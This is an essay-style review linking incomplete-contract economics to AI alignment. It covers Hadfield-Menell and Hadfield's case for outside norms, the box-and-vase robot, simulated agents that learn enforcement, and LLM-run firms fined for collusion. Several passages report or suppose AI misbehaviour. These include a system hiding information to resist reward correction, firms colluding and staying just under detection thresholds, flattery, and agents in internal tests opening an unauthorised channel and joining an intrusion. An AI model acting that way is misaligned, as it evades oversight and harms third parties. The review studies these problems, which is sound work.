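Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, questioned whether a surprise such as the ash should matter to fully rational people. Economists' models assumed that the parties couldn't describe future events but could work out the chances of gaining or losing various amounts. For example, the plant's owner expects the mine to exploit the contract somehow but doesn't know that the issue will be ash. Maskin and Tirole argued that if people can foresee that much, they can write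 a contract about the gains and losses and fill in the physical details later.

In a version of one of their examples, a buyer will need a machine in ten years that nobody can yet describe. Both sides know that the right machine will be worth $1 million to her and that any other will be worthless. Under the contract, the seller will propose a machine when the time comes, and the buyer will either take it for just under $1 million or refuse it and pay nothing. The seller gets paid only for proposing the right machine, and the two can share the expected profit through a payment at the start.

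Contracting is harder when the contract depends on facts the parties know but can't prove to a court, because either side might lie. Maskin and Tirole's solution is to let each challenge the other's claims at the risk of a large fine. Hart explains how this could work for the coal mine. Suppose the contract repays the manager for part of her costs, so she keeps some of any saving but also has a reason to exaggerate her costs. Her true cost is $40 a ton, but she claims $60.

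1. The plant challenges her, claiming that the cost is $40, and she pays a large fine to a third party.
2. She then gets a chance to supply the coal at the halfway price of $50.
3. If she accepts, she has shown that she lied, because she would lose $10 a ton if her cost were really $60. The plant receives her fine.
4. If she refuses, the challenge has failed, and the plant pays a fine to the third party.

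At a true cost of $40, she would gain $10 a ton by accepting. She can therefore expect the plant to catch her if she lies, so she tells the truth from the start and nobody pays a fine. The contract now rewards her for cutting costs even if she doesn't own the mine, which removes one of the main reasons for letting her own it.

Maskin and Tirole acknowledged that the basic form of their result requires the parties to be able to commit not to renegotiate, although a further version allows renegotiation if they dislike risk. The method can also fail when the contract needs to depend on a fact that no longer affects anyone's gains or losses. Suppose a widget comes out blue if the worker tried hard and red if she didn't, and the buyer doesn't care about the colour. A contract that mentioned colour could pay her for effort alone. If nobody foresees the colours, her pay has to depend on the widget's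 quality, which is partly luck.

In *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Hart and Moore replied with a model in which contracts do stay incomplete. Hart later said that he wasn't very comfortable with the model's assumptions, including that the parties don't mind risk, can't involve a third party and can always renegotiate. He also cites Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2012), who found that Maskin and Tirole's method is fragile if the parties are even slightly unsure of each other's knowledge. Eighteen years after the objection appeared, he knew of no real contract that used the method. He concluded that people aren't fully rational.

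In Hart and Moore's newer theory, a contract shapes what people think is fair, and those who feel badly treated do less than they could. Hart tested this in a laboratory experiment with Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder. Buyers could offer a fixed price, which ended up close to 10, or a flexible one that let them pick any price from that level up to 16. The seller's cost was usually 10 but sometimes 16, so only the flexible contract guaranteed a trade, and fully rational buyers would always have chosen it. But when costs were low, many sellers with flexible contracts retaliated against the buyer's choice of price, even though retaliating cost them something. Sellers rarely retaliated under fixed contracts, which earned buyers more on average.

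The objection exposed a weakness in the theory but did less damage to its practical lessons. Hart admits that there is still no widely accepted theory of incomplete contracts. Maskin (2002), in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, said he valued the theory's insights about ownership and disputed only its foundations. His and Tirole's method also protects only parties to the contract who can challenge false claims.

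### Terms, authority and enforcement

The word "incomplete" covers three different questions: what the terms are, who decides when the terms don't cover a situation, and who enforces the decision. They are easy to confuse because a court can often answer all three. In *Wood v. Lucy*, the same court system could determine what Wood had promised, had the authority to do so, and could order damages.

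In other cases, finding a fair or correct term, having the authority to impose it and being able to enforce it are separate matters. If the plant's owner buys the mine, the owner can decide about the ash, but that doesn't make the decision fair. A language model may recover a missing term correctly without having any authority to impose it. A judge has that authority but may be unable to make a bankrupt farmer pay. Macaulay's businesspeople could often enforce a promise without a judge by threatening to take their orders elsewhere, but people harmed by a supplier could not use that threat if they had never bought anything from it.

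## The argument that alignment needs norms from outside the objective

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted people who build AI systems to learn from this work on contracts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, his mother, is an economist and legal scholar. Their central argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers can't write a reward function that gives the right value to every action in every situation.
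2. People have the same trouble with contracts, and they manage because a normative order supplies the missing terms. A normative order is a community's shared system for classing acts as acceptable or punishable and for enforcing that classification.
3. The content of a normative order varies too much between places, times and circumstances for anyone to write it down in advance.
4. Any robust solution to the alignment problem must therefore draw on norms outside the reward function.

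The authors rightly call the conclusion a conjecture, because the premises show how people cope with gaps but don't rule out other approaches. Elsewhere in the paper they are less careful and write that alignment will "inevitably" require tools of this kind.

In *Interview with Gillian Hadfield*, Patel (2025) asked Hadfield whether anyone could prove that alignment is impossible without norms from outside the objective. Hadfield offered no proof but argued that any agents who need one another, human or artificial, will need shared rules. She said that a single superintelligence that needed nobody would have no reason to respond to people at all, and in that case "we're cooked." The conjecture that alignment needs outside norms is therefore most plausible for AI systems that depend on people or on each other.

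### Gaps in contracts and gaps in rewards

To support the first premise, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield look for a counterpart in reward design to each reason that contracts have gaps.

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The parties can't think of everything | Designers can't think of everything | A robot meets an object that wasn't there in training |
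| More drafting costs too much | More engineering costs too much | Designers skip rare cases they could have covered |
| A court couldn't verify the facts | Nobody knows how to teach the behaviour | A car should make room for other drivers so that traffic flows |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | A company releases a system now and corrects it later |
| A third party will fill the gap | A third party will fill the gap | A human reviewer decides unusual cases |
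| One side stays silent for advantage | Designers withhold information on purpose | Hiding which data came from a simulation can help a system cope with real data |

They conclude that gaps in a reward function are routine and mostly unavoidable. The parallel is closest in the first three rows of the table. Relying on later revision is riskier with an AI system than with a restaurant's agreement on the price of peas, because a system already in use can harm many people before anyone revises it.

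Patel doubted the first premise, suggesting that many standard examples, such as the boat that circled for points, are simply cases of badly designed rewards. Hadfield agreed that rewarding the boat for winning would have fixed that one, but said designers can't do this for everything. She also pointed out that nobody will buy a racing program that loses races, so the market corrects some narrow failures. The market helps less when a general-purpose agent sets prices or signs contracts, because the harm may fall on people who never bought the agent. The first premise is therefore much stronger for an agent that runs a shop than for a program that plays one game.

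Economics offers some ways to repair the objective itself. Holmström and Milgrom's work on teachers' pay suggests that designers should weaken a self-driving car's reward for speed, because speed is easier to measure than courtesy to other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider the equivalent of selling a firm to its manager. For example, Google could have rewarded its photo-tagging system for how well the company did overall, including its advertising revenue, staff retention and publicity, all of which the gorilla tags probably hurt.

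But such a reward would count offence only when it harmed Google, and every added measure is another proxy. The authors think there is more to learn from contract law than from the economics of contracts.

### The boxes and the vase

Their main example comes from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. When its owner puts it to work, a vase of water stands in its path. The reward function doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. Designers could penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, but moving boxes changes them too.

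If the owner hires a human worker on the same terms, at $1 a box, the worker will walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by an implied term that penalizes breaking the vase. She might have to pay for it, lose her job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed.

Suppose the detour means that she moves five fewer boxes, which costs her $5. If she expects a 90% chance of having to pay for a $60 vase, knocking it over would cost her $54 on average, so she would take the detour. The robot's calculation includes the $5 but not the $54.

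Implied terms also protect the worker, who can expect that the law won't require her to finish the job if the owner locks her out. She and the owner can safely agree to a contract with many gaps because they can both roughly predict how their community would fill them.

A designer could simply add a rule against breaking vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield change the story three times to show why this wouldn't be enough:

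- The worker has a deadline and can't meet it without knocking over the vase.
- The boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and nobody cares about the vase.
- The patients need the equipment, but the vase is sacred, and they believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make their recovery less likely.

In the second case she should go straight through, but a rule against breaking vases would forbid it. A rule that put medical need first would handle that case but would be harder to defend in the third, where the patients themselves might object. The deadline case has no clear answer until we know what the deadline is for and what the vase is worth. Exceptions could cover all three cases, but someone could always think of a fourth that they don't cover.

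That supports the third premise only up to a point. A designer might write a short rule that works most of the time, such as "don't break things unless a life is at stake, and ask if you're unsure." But the last part of that rule requires the robot to ask someone outside its reward function, which is what the authors recommend.

### Why norms are not preferences

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the worker's common sense as knowledge of what her community would punish, which they distinguish from knowledge of what people want. A preference is one person's ranking of one thing above another, while a norm is a stable pattern of behaviour in a group that emerges from how its members respond to one another.

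Drivers in Britain and France, for example, share a preference for driving on the same side as everyone else, but the norm is to keep left in Britain and right in France. If a survey asked British drivers which side they preferred, most would probably say the left, but only because other people drive there. In such cases the norm produces the preference, which is why the authors deny that preferences are more basic than norms.

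"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" accepts that a full account of norms would start from what individuals perceive, value and do. Someone who knew everyone's preferences and what everyone expected of everyone else might be able to work out the norm. But the paper argues that preferences alone aren't enough, so a system that learns what each person wants must also learn what people expect of each other.

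Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, another interview with Hadfield, describes two studies that support this. In the first, researchers asked people among the Turkana of Kenya, whose elders settle disputes, whether they would help enforce a ruling that a goat thief must pay three goats. In early results, people felt much less obliged to help if the elders hadn't announced their meeting in every village, as the rules require. The penalty was the same either way, so a record of which penalties people prefer wouldn't show the difference.

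In the second study, one group of people judged whether an outfit in a picture had short sleeves, and another group judged whether the same outfit broke a rule against short sleeves. The second group was generally less willing to find a violation than the first was to find short sleeves. A developer who collected factual labels and applied the rule to them automatically would therefore build a system that finds more violations than the community would.

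### Guilt, damages and bargaining

A robot has no wages, friends or reputation to lose, and it feels no guilt. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that external penalties seem hard to transfer to a machine, but they are more hopeful about internal penalties. People learn to judge themselves as others would, which Adam Smith described as an "impartial spectator" in the mind. Very young children criticise people for breaking the rules of a game the children have only just learned. Designers could build similar self-judgement into a system by making it lose points whenever it predicts that a community would judge its action wrongful.

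But somebody has to choose how many points the robot loses for a predicted wrong. If the penalty is 50 points and each box earns one, the robot will spare the vase when the detour means five fewer boxes and break it when the detour means sixty fewer. The penalty would have to grow with how seriously the community takes the act, and the robot would have to learn this too and could get it wrong. *Institutional AI* (2026), a framework for governing groups of AI agents, relies on outside controls instead. It notes that human institutions rely on moral commitment, emotion and concern for reputation, and warns that an AI agent may override a norm that gets in the way of its goal. It therefore proposes explicit mechanisms that people can verify.

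Hadfield's 2025 talk *Alignment is social* describes two ways the law could make someone pay damages when an AI agent causes harm. Every agent could be traceable to a person or company that is legally responsible for it, or people could sue the agent itself, as they sue corporations. Suing the agent would help only if it had assets to seize.

Relying on predicted punishment has a worse problem. The 2018 paper describes a worker who avoids the vase when she concludes that her community would punish breaking it and "plows on through otherwise." Taken literally, this means she would also break the vase if she could escape punishment by hiding the pieces.

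Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, deal with this by separating normative competence from normative compliance. Competence is the ability to predict what a community will class as wrong and punish. Compliance means keeping to the community's rules even when punishment is unlikely. They measure compliance by counting how many more punishable acts a system commits than it would if it followed the community's settled pattern. A robot that secretly broke three vases might look competent, but all three would count against its compliance. The distinction clarifies what designers should aim for, but it doesn't help them detect hidden violations.

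Another objection is that contracts involve two parties who each want something, whereas a designer gives a machine its goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield agree that the two don't bargain over the reward. But once a system pursues a stated reward that differs from what people want, each side may gain at the other's expense. A more capable system might also withhold information to stop people from rewriting its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people may have to "buy out" such a system by designing its original reward so that it loses nothing when they change it.

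That last idea is speculative, and the argument about missing terms doesn't depend on it. Courts fill gaps in wills even though executors never negotiated the terms. The lack of bargaining still matters, because in *Wood v. Lucy* Cardozo could infer a promise from a deal that both sides had made for their own benefit. With a robot, the missing terms can come only from the owner's purposes and the community's rules, and the owner may have written the reward without consulting others whose property the robot could damage.

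### Communities with bad norms

A system that can read any community's norms can also follow bad ones. In a town that punished shopkeepers for serving black customers, an agent that avoided punishable acts would have turned those customers away.

Hadfield accepts that many communities have terrible values and calls this "the human problem." She doesn't think researchers should solve it by choosing good values and building them into the machine, because that would be undemocratic and not robust. Patel asked whether she was committing the naturalistic fallacy by deriving how AI should behave from how human societies happen to work. She replied that her claim is about what works, since people need order to achieve their goals and so won't want to admit agents who can't follow their rules.

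This answers the charge of fallacy but gives her no grounds to object to the segregated town, which may be orderly. The 2026 essay goes further by limiting its aim to democratic orders, which recognise everyone's equal worth and let members reshape their institutions. It also calls for agents that can tell a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mistake. These are improvements, but equal worth is a moral standard that the authors have added to their theory of order. Even if alignment needs norms from outside the objective, those norms don't guarantee good behaviour.

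### Models that already know about vases

In 2018 it was natural to imagine a robot with information only about boxes. Since then, language models have trained on many accounts of people breaking things and others getting angry. A current model can produce the answer that the robot should walk around the vase, and an explanation of why the trauma patients change that answer. If the model already contains the missing terms, designers may not need to look for them elsewhere.

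Because of the objection, the vase no longer works as an example of something a machine can't know. The objection weakens the conclusion less, partly because Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield asked for norms from outside the reward function for a particular application, and such norms could still be inside the machine. For example, a model could have learned them from human writing before anyone gave it a reward for carrying boxes.

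The objection also confuses knowing a norm with being moved by it, or with having the authority to settle disputes over it. Language models have made the most progress on knowing norms. An audience member at Hadfield's talk asked whether developers could extract people's knowledge of shared norms by training on human feedback. Hadfield agreed that people carry a model of those norms in their heads, but said that a stored copy goes out of date. Rules about masks, for instance, changed quickly during Covid.

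*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), which Hadfield co-wrote, gives similar examples. A model trained mostly on text from before the pandemic might treat remote work as unprofessional, and one that doesn't know where a user lives might recommend a bar in a place that prohibits alcohol. Newer data would fix the first problem and asking for the user's location would fix the second, so these examples don't show a lasting limit.

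Unwritten local rules are harder for models to learn. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), again including Hadfield, put language-model agents into small groups that enforced invented rules by refusing to talk to anyone who broke them. Agents with only a memory of past conversations mostly failed to learn the rules. Agents with an added component for inferring norms did better, but they also copied other members' meaningless habits. The researchers chose arbitrary rules so that the models couldn't already know them, and they didn't test people on the same task. The results are therefore little evidence about widely known norms, such as not knocking over a vase, but they do suggest that a model may struggle in a workplace with unwritten customs.

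Knowing a norm doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Stanczak and colleagues apply the contract analogy to language models by treating the reward for an output as the model's contract. They note that a model may write long, padded answers because these score well, even if they don't help the user. Carefully worded prompts can also get a model to produce harmful answers that its training was meant to prevent. Knowing more about norms wouldn't necessarily prevent either problem. GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged, was a failure of this kind.

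The objection is weakest on the question of authority. The Knight essay imagines an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. In one case, a local official sends a message urging the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. In another, a supplier's salesperson sends emails insulting a racial group or a political party. Some communities would want the agent to ignore the salesperson's opinions, and others would want it to find another supplier. The essay stresses that outside norms, like contracts, have gaps and conflicts. If a community hasn't yet decided a question, a model can't have learned the community's answer. It can predict what the community would decide, perhaps very accurately, but the prediction doesn't bind anyone.

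Stanczak and colleagues see a limit in the contract analogy. If we treat alignment as a contract to be completed, we may see only a drafting problem between a principal and an agent, and forget the political conflicts over what the contract should contain. They would rather let the people affected help decide what models optimise for. This position is close to Rahwan's and faces the same difficulty. They call for better ways to take part and for institutions to support them, but don't say who decides when the participants disagree.

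### Five things an objective cannot supply for itself

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument and the replies to its critics imply that an objective needs at least five things from outside, though the pair don't list them.

The first role for outside norms is to settle value conflicts. An objective that weighs a sacred vase against a delay in treatment already contains a decision about how much each matters. A machine can apply those weights, but choosing them requires a standard, which must itself be chosen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Arrow and Sen for the point that a coherent measure of social welfare requires collective judgements about which values to pursue.

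Agreed rules also have to be interpreted, because they never cover every case. Designers can add a rule about how to read the other rules, but it will have unclear cases too. Hadfield raises this objection to training models on written constitutions. A phrase like "due process" is useful in a legal system because courts have procedures for deciding who may argue, what counts as evidence and what happens when judges disagree.

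The Knight essay proposes Model Specification Institutions to do similar work for AI. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write a standard, build a collection of example judgements and answer agents' questions as they arose. For example, a retailers' association could set one up to decide how agents should respond to political pressure over suppliers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses these institutions among the things AI agents will need.

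Enforcement has to come from outside the reward function, which can penalise a broken vase only if the designer chose to count it and the system detects it, and can't penalise the designer for leaving out vases to save money. In human communities, other people do much of the enforcing by refusing to hire or trade with offenders. The essay argues that AI agents should join in, for example by avoiding companies that ignore court orders. Otherwise, those companies would have less to fear as agents took over more of the buying and selling.

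Objectives also need revision. A system that evaluates every option by its current objective will usually score a change to that objective as a loss. Designers can make a system uncertain about its reward, so that correction is valuable to it, but someone still has to supply the correction and needs a reason for it other than the old objective. Communities must change their rules while keeping them predictable enough to plan around. Legislatures can do this. When they began to require seat belts, people could still rely on the rest of the law.

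Finally, an objective needs legitimacy, which gives people a reason to accept a decision that goes against them. Hadfield told Patel that a correct answer matters less than whether most people think the reasoning is fair. General acceptance isn't enough for legitimacy, since a majority may be content with a procedure that mistreats everyone else. Still, the Turkana study suggests that people care how a decision was made, even when they know what was decided. Under the essay's proposal, democratic procedures would determine who sits on a Model Specification Institution, much as the law determines who sits on a jury. A developer can't make an objective legitimate by adding a term to it, because people's reason to accept the objective depends on who chose it and how.

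## Experiments with agents that learn and enforce a community's norms

In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, a worker walks around the vase because she can predict what her community would punish. A machine could do the same only if the community punishes reliably and the machine can learn what the community punishes. Since 2018, researchers have built small simulated communities to study both conditions, first with simple programs and more recently with language models.

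### Trivial rules that reveal who will punish

Among the Awá, a people of Brazil, men put only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke. Neither practice seems to help them hunt, but the others mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls such norms "silly rules", meaning that following them brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, but stresses that they can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

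"Legible Normativity for AI Alignment: The Value of Silly Rules" argues that silly rules, which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare, help people judge whether their group would enforce its important rules. Its model has groups of 100 members, some of whom always punish rule-breakers while the rest never do. In each encounter, one member is the potential victim of a violation and another is a bystander. When an important rule is at stake, the victim gains a point if the bystander is a punisher and loses a point if not. Members therefore gain on average only if more than half the group are punishers. They don't know the true share, so they estimate it from the bystanders they meet, and they can quit at any time. An encounter over a silly rule doesn't change the victim's score, but it still reveals whether the bystander is a punisher. Punishers signal in every encounter that they would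 act, which slightly lowers their own scores.

The researchers varied this cost, the share of encounters that involved silly rules, and how much evidence members started with. They added silly encounters to the important ones instead of replacing them, so if 90% of encounters were silly, a member had nine silly encounters for every important one.

When members already had good evidence that 60% of the group were punishers, silly rules only made them worse off, and groups with many such rules shrank or collapsed more often. Silly rules helped when members became unsure of that share. The model represents a weak belief as if each member had seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, which gives an estimate of 1.2/2, or 60%. Meeting a single non-punisher lowers it to 1.2/3, or 40%, so one unlucky encounter could drive a member out of a group that was still mostly punishers. Low-stakes silly rules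 let members collect more evidence before they had lost much. About 75% of the groups in which 90% of encounters involved silly rules lasted 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules had lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which was better for their members because they could now expect to lose by staying.

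The model gives a possible explanation for silly rules, but its agents know every rule from the start, so it can't show how a machine would learn one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also leave open what would happen if many self-driving cars ignored the silly rules of the road. Human drivers might then find it harder to tell whether other people still enforced the important ones.

### A taboo on harmless berries

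*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that had to learn how to punish. Eight players at a time moved around a grid and collected berries of 24 colours, worth four points each. One colour was poisonous. A player who ate a poisonous berry earned only one point per berry starting 100 steps later, and the delay made it very hard to trace the harm to its cause.

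Players could also fire a "punishing beam", which cost the shooter 20 points and the target 35. The researchers compared three versions of the game:

- In the first, there was no taboo.
- In the second, eating the poisonous colour marked a player in a way that others could see. Anyone who hit a marked player received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.
- In the third, eating one particular harmless colour also marked a player.

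The players never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo, but they avoided it with one taboo and more consistently with two. They first learned to stop shooting unmarked players, then to hit marked ones, and they ate fewer forbidden berries only after punishment had become reliable. The silly taboo seems to have helped by giving them more practice at punishing. Some populations with one taboo later went back to shooting innocent players, but none with two did.

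The second taboo had a downside, because even a justified punishment lowered the group's total score by a net 20 points. In the 2020 results, groups with two taboos had clearly higher total scores only in the middle of training. The benefit tended to be larger with more players or a longer delay before the poison acted, though it didn't rise steadily with either. A later version published in the journal PNAS, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), reports that the extra taboo improved overall returns.

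The designers chose the taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded the punishers, so the agents never had to work out what counted as an offence. Rewarding punishment may also have different effects among people. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes experiments in which one person divided some money and another could punish the divider. Paying the punishers made dividers less cooperative, but this effect disappeared when the rules allowed punishment only of dividers who kept everything. The berry game was closer to this restricted version, because players always lost points for shooting an unmarked player.

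### Learning from public punishments

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues let norms emerge from the agents' own behaviour. Every agent had access to a record of who had punished whom and who had chosen not to punish. They compare this record to a shared database of drivers honking at each other, from which a self-driving car could learn the customs of a new city.

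Each agent used the record to train a classifier that predicted whether the group would punish what another player was doing. The agent earned a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicted disapproval, and lost twice that amount for punishing when the classifier didn't.

In one game, 16 players planted and ate berries of three colours. Berries of each colour grew faster the more of the field that colour filled, so everyone could gain if the group settled on one. But half the players preferred red and half preferred green, and all would rather eat than plant. When the agents had classifiers, the most common colour filled more than half the field on average, and the group got more reward than ordinary learning agents did, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishments. The number of punishments stayed about the same, so the improvement must have come from how players used them.

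Some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred. If players happened to plant blue early on and punish those who didn't, the classifiers learned this pattern and the agents then enforced it. Such agents can learn a community's norm accurately and still help entrench one that serves its members badly.

Vinitsky and colleagues then varied the design in a second game, in which players had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the full record. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. The researchers aren't sure why. Once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it, and so may stop predicting the group's disapproval. Freezing the classifiers partway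 through training produced lasting gains, but a frozen classifier can't keep up with changing norms, which is a problem for anyone who wants machines to learn them.

### Language models as newcomers

Language models already encode a lot about human norms, so the newer experiments concern the rules of a particular group. Several institutions in a group may claim to decide its rules. In 2024, Sarkar and colleagues worked on agents that identify which one their group treats as authoritative.

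In Wynn and colleagues' experiment with invented rules, the newcomer was a small language model that worked on 50 difficult multiple-choice questions with two established members. It could read their reasoning only if its message followed the rule, such as including a star or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". Otherwise they answered "No response." The researchers used 48 rules and four designs of "normative module", a component that edits the newcomer's message to fit what it has inferred about the group.

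The simplest module, which edited each message to match the patterns in earlier conversations, followed the rule about 61% of the time. Averaged over the four designs, modules using Gemma 4 31B followed the rules 69% of the time and those using GPT-5 Nano 35%. Modules followed rules about adding a symbol or a fixed phrase 61% of the time, but rules about using a word an exact number of times only 17% of the time. Some gaps had little to do with difficulty. One module opened its messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" only 2% of the time, though an agent that understood what the group was punishing should have found the two rules equally easy.

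Even a module that had found the rule could confuse it with other members' habits. One identified a lightning-bolt symbol as part of the rule but added a star and the words "side" and "velmish", which were only habits. The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave the established members wordy habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Copying these left little room for the answer, yet the agents didn't copy more selectively. With Gemma 4 31B, accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half. By contrast, young children in an earlier study copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside.

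The instructions may explain part of these results. The agents with only a memory of past discussions may have failed partly because they weren't told that a hidden rule might exist. They were told to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others wouldn't engage, while the modules were told to look for a rule or match a pattern. So the comparison can't show whether the memory-only agents failed to infer the rule or didn't suspect there was one. The wording may also explain some of the copied habits, since a module told to match the group's patterns will naturally pick up its habits. It can't be the whole explanation, because modules told to find the enforced rule also copied habits, though somewhat less.

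### Fines for colluding firms

Learning a rule does little good if an agent gains more by breaking it. In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested the outside controls that *Institutional AI* recommends, using a simulated market with two firms and two products.

A language model ran each firm and decided every round how much of each product to make. The price of a product fell as the firms made more of it. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but each could specialise in one product and leave the other to its rival, which would keep prices up. The researchers compared a market with no rules, one in which each firm's instructions banned collusion, and one with a published rulebook and penalties.

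Under the rulebook, a program monitored each firm's output and market share for signs of collusion. A second program issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension from the market. Firms that resumed competing could earn credits against their fines. Before each decision, each firm read a notice describing its status and how to improve it.

The penalties rest on a simple condition:

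chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

If colluding would bring a firm that doesn't care about the rule an extra $300, and the chance of a penalty is 60%, a penalty must be at least $500 to deter the firm.

The researchers ran each version 90 times with three language models, in matched and mixed pairs. They graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Rulebook and penalties |
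|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Penalties lowered the average collusion grade in all six pairings. The ban had mixed effects. The grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini ran both.

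This is good evidence that these models respond to penalties more reliably than to a bare prohibition. The evidence that the penalties restored competition is weaker, because the researchers graded collusion by market concentration and specialisation, which were also among the signs that triggered penalties. A firm could stay just below the thresholds without competing much harder, and the researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds invite this. Total profit fell by 16%, but fines account for part of that. Feedback may also have helped, since firms under the rulebook got regular notices about their conduct while firms under the ban had the same text throughout.

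The system imposed 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, and no run earned a grade of 0, so the firms had not simply learned to avoid enforcement.

### When the norms change

None of these experiments changed a norm after the agents had learned it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots trained on material such as children's stories may keep following norms that people have dropped. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that models trained to use judgement should in principle cope better with change than models trained to follow fixed rules.

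Wynn and colleagues' set-up would make it easy to test how a newcomer handles a change in the rules. Halfway through the questions, the established members could start requiring a dagger instead of a star. The newcomer would probably struggle even if it were good at inferring rules, because it mostly watches the others early on and takes part later. Once it broke the new rule, it would see only refusals and no example of what the group now wanted, whereas a person in that position could ask somebody.

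Agents in real use can also develop norms that nobody designed. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent that was good at fitting in with that group might have learned to join the intrusion.

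Törnberg proposes putting matched populations of agents under different rules and comparing the results. He warns that institutions designed for people may work differently for agents. For example, a bad reputation is a weak penalty for an agent whose operator can copy or replace it.

### Avoiding penalties or accepting the rule

In the experiments where agents learned to comply, they did so because they lost points, information or profit when they broke a rule. Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents a separate motive to punish in line with the group, but none to obey. *Institutional AI* counts relying on penalties as an advantage, because its penalties don't depend on an agent's goodwill. However, violations must be detected before they can be penalized, which is harder if an agent is trying to hide them.

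*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes people who follow a norm because they fear punishment from people who find compliance itself rewarding. It suggests measuring how much their compliance depends on outside rewards. In the simulated market, the researchers could stop the fines halfway through and see whether the firms went back to dividing the products between them. If they did, the fines would have only changed what was profitable. If the firms kept competing, they might still be doing so out of habit, because the models carry notes on strategy from one round to the next.

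Whether an agent accepts a rule matters much more when nobody is watching it. A regulator doesn't need firms to believe in competition as long as it can see what they produce and charge, but a household robot often works unobserved.

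## Law as a source of the missing terms

The difference between avoiding penalties and accepting a rule also matters for AI agents that do office work. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes an "AI henchman" as an agent that is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever this would help the user and the risk seems worth taking. A henchman would still avoid many crimes, because getting caught would hurt its user. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to instead build "law-following" agents, which would serve their users but refuse to act illegally, even if nobody would find out.

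Courts already use law to supply terms that people leave out of contracts, so law is an obvious place to look for the terms missing from an AI system's instructions. But this could mean three different things:

- AI systems should obey the law, even when a user tells them not to.
- They should interpret their own instructions as lawyers interpret statutes, for instance by following precedents.
- Courts or similar institutions should settle the cases that the instructions leave open.

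Each of these is possible without the others. A chatbot could obey every statute and still interpret "be helpful" in an unusual way. Another could interpret its instructions as carefully as a judge would, even instructions to commit fraud. Neither case gives courts a role.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on obedience and interpretation, and adds the idea of modeling a system's design on legal relationships. An AI assistant that handles money, for example, might owe its user the kind of loyalty a trustee owes, and ask before doing anything outside its authority. This wouldn't give courts a role either.

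### The case for obeying the law

In early 2024 Google's image generator, Gemini, drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. It also refused to draw a white couple, although it drew couples of other races. Google had been trying to make the pictures more varied, and critics concluded that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. O'Keefe and colleagues think the critics had a point about who chooses the values. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

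1. An agent that simply does what its user wants will help a user who wants to commit a crime, so it needs some further limit.
2. If developers set that limit according to their own values, a very small group imposes a contested morality on everyone else.
3. In a republic, elected legislatures make the law and independent courts check it. No other single source of values has a better claim to acceptance.
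4. When an agent needs a limit beyond its user's wishes, developers should therefore look mainly to the law.

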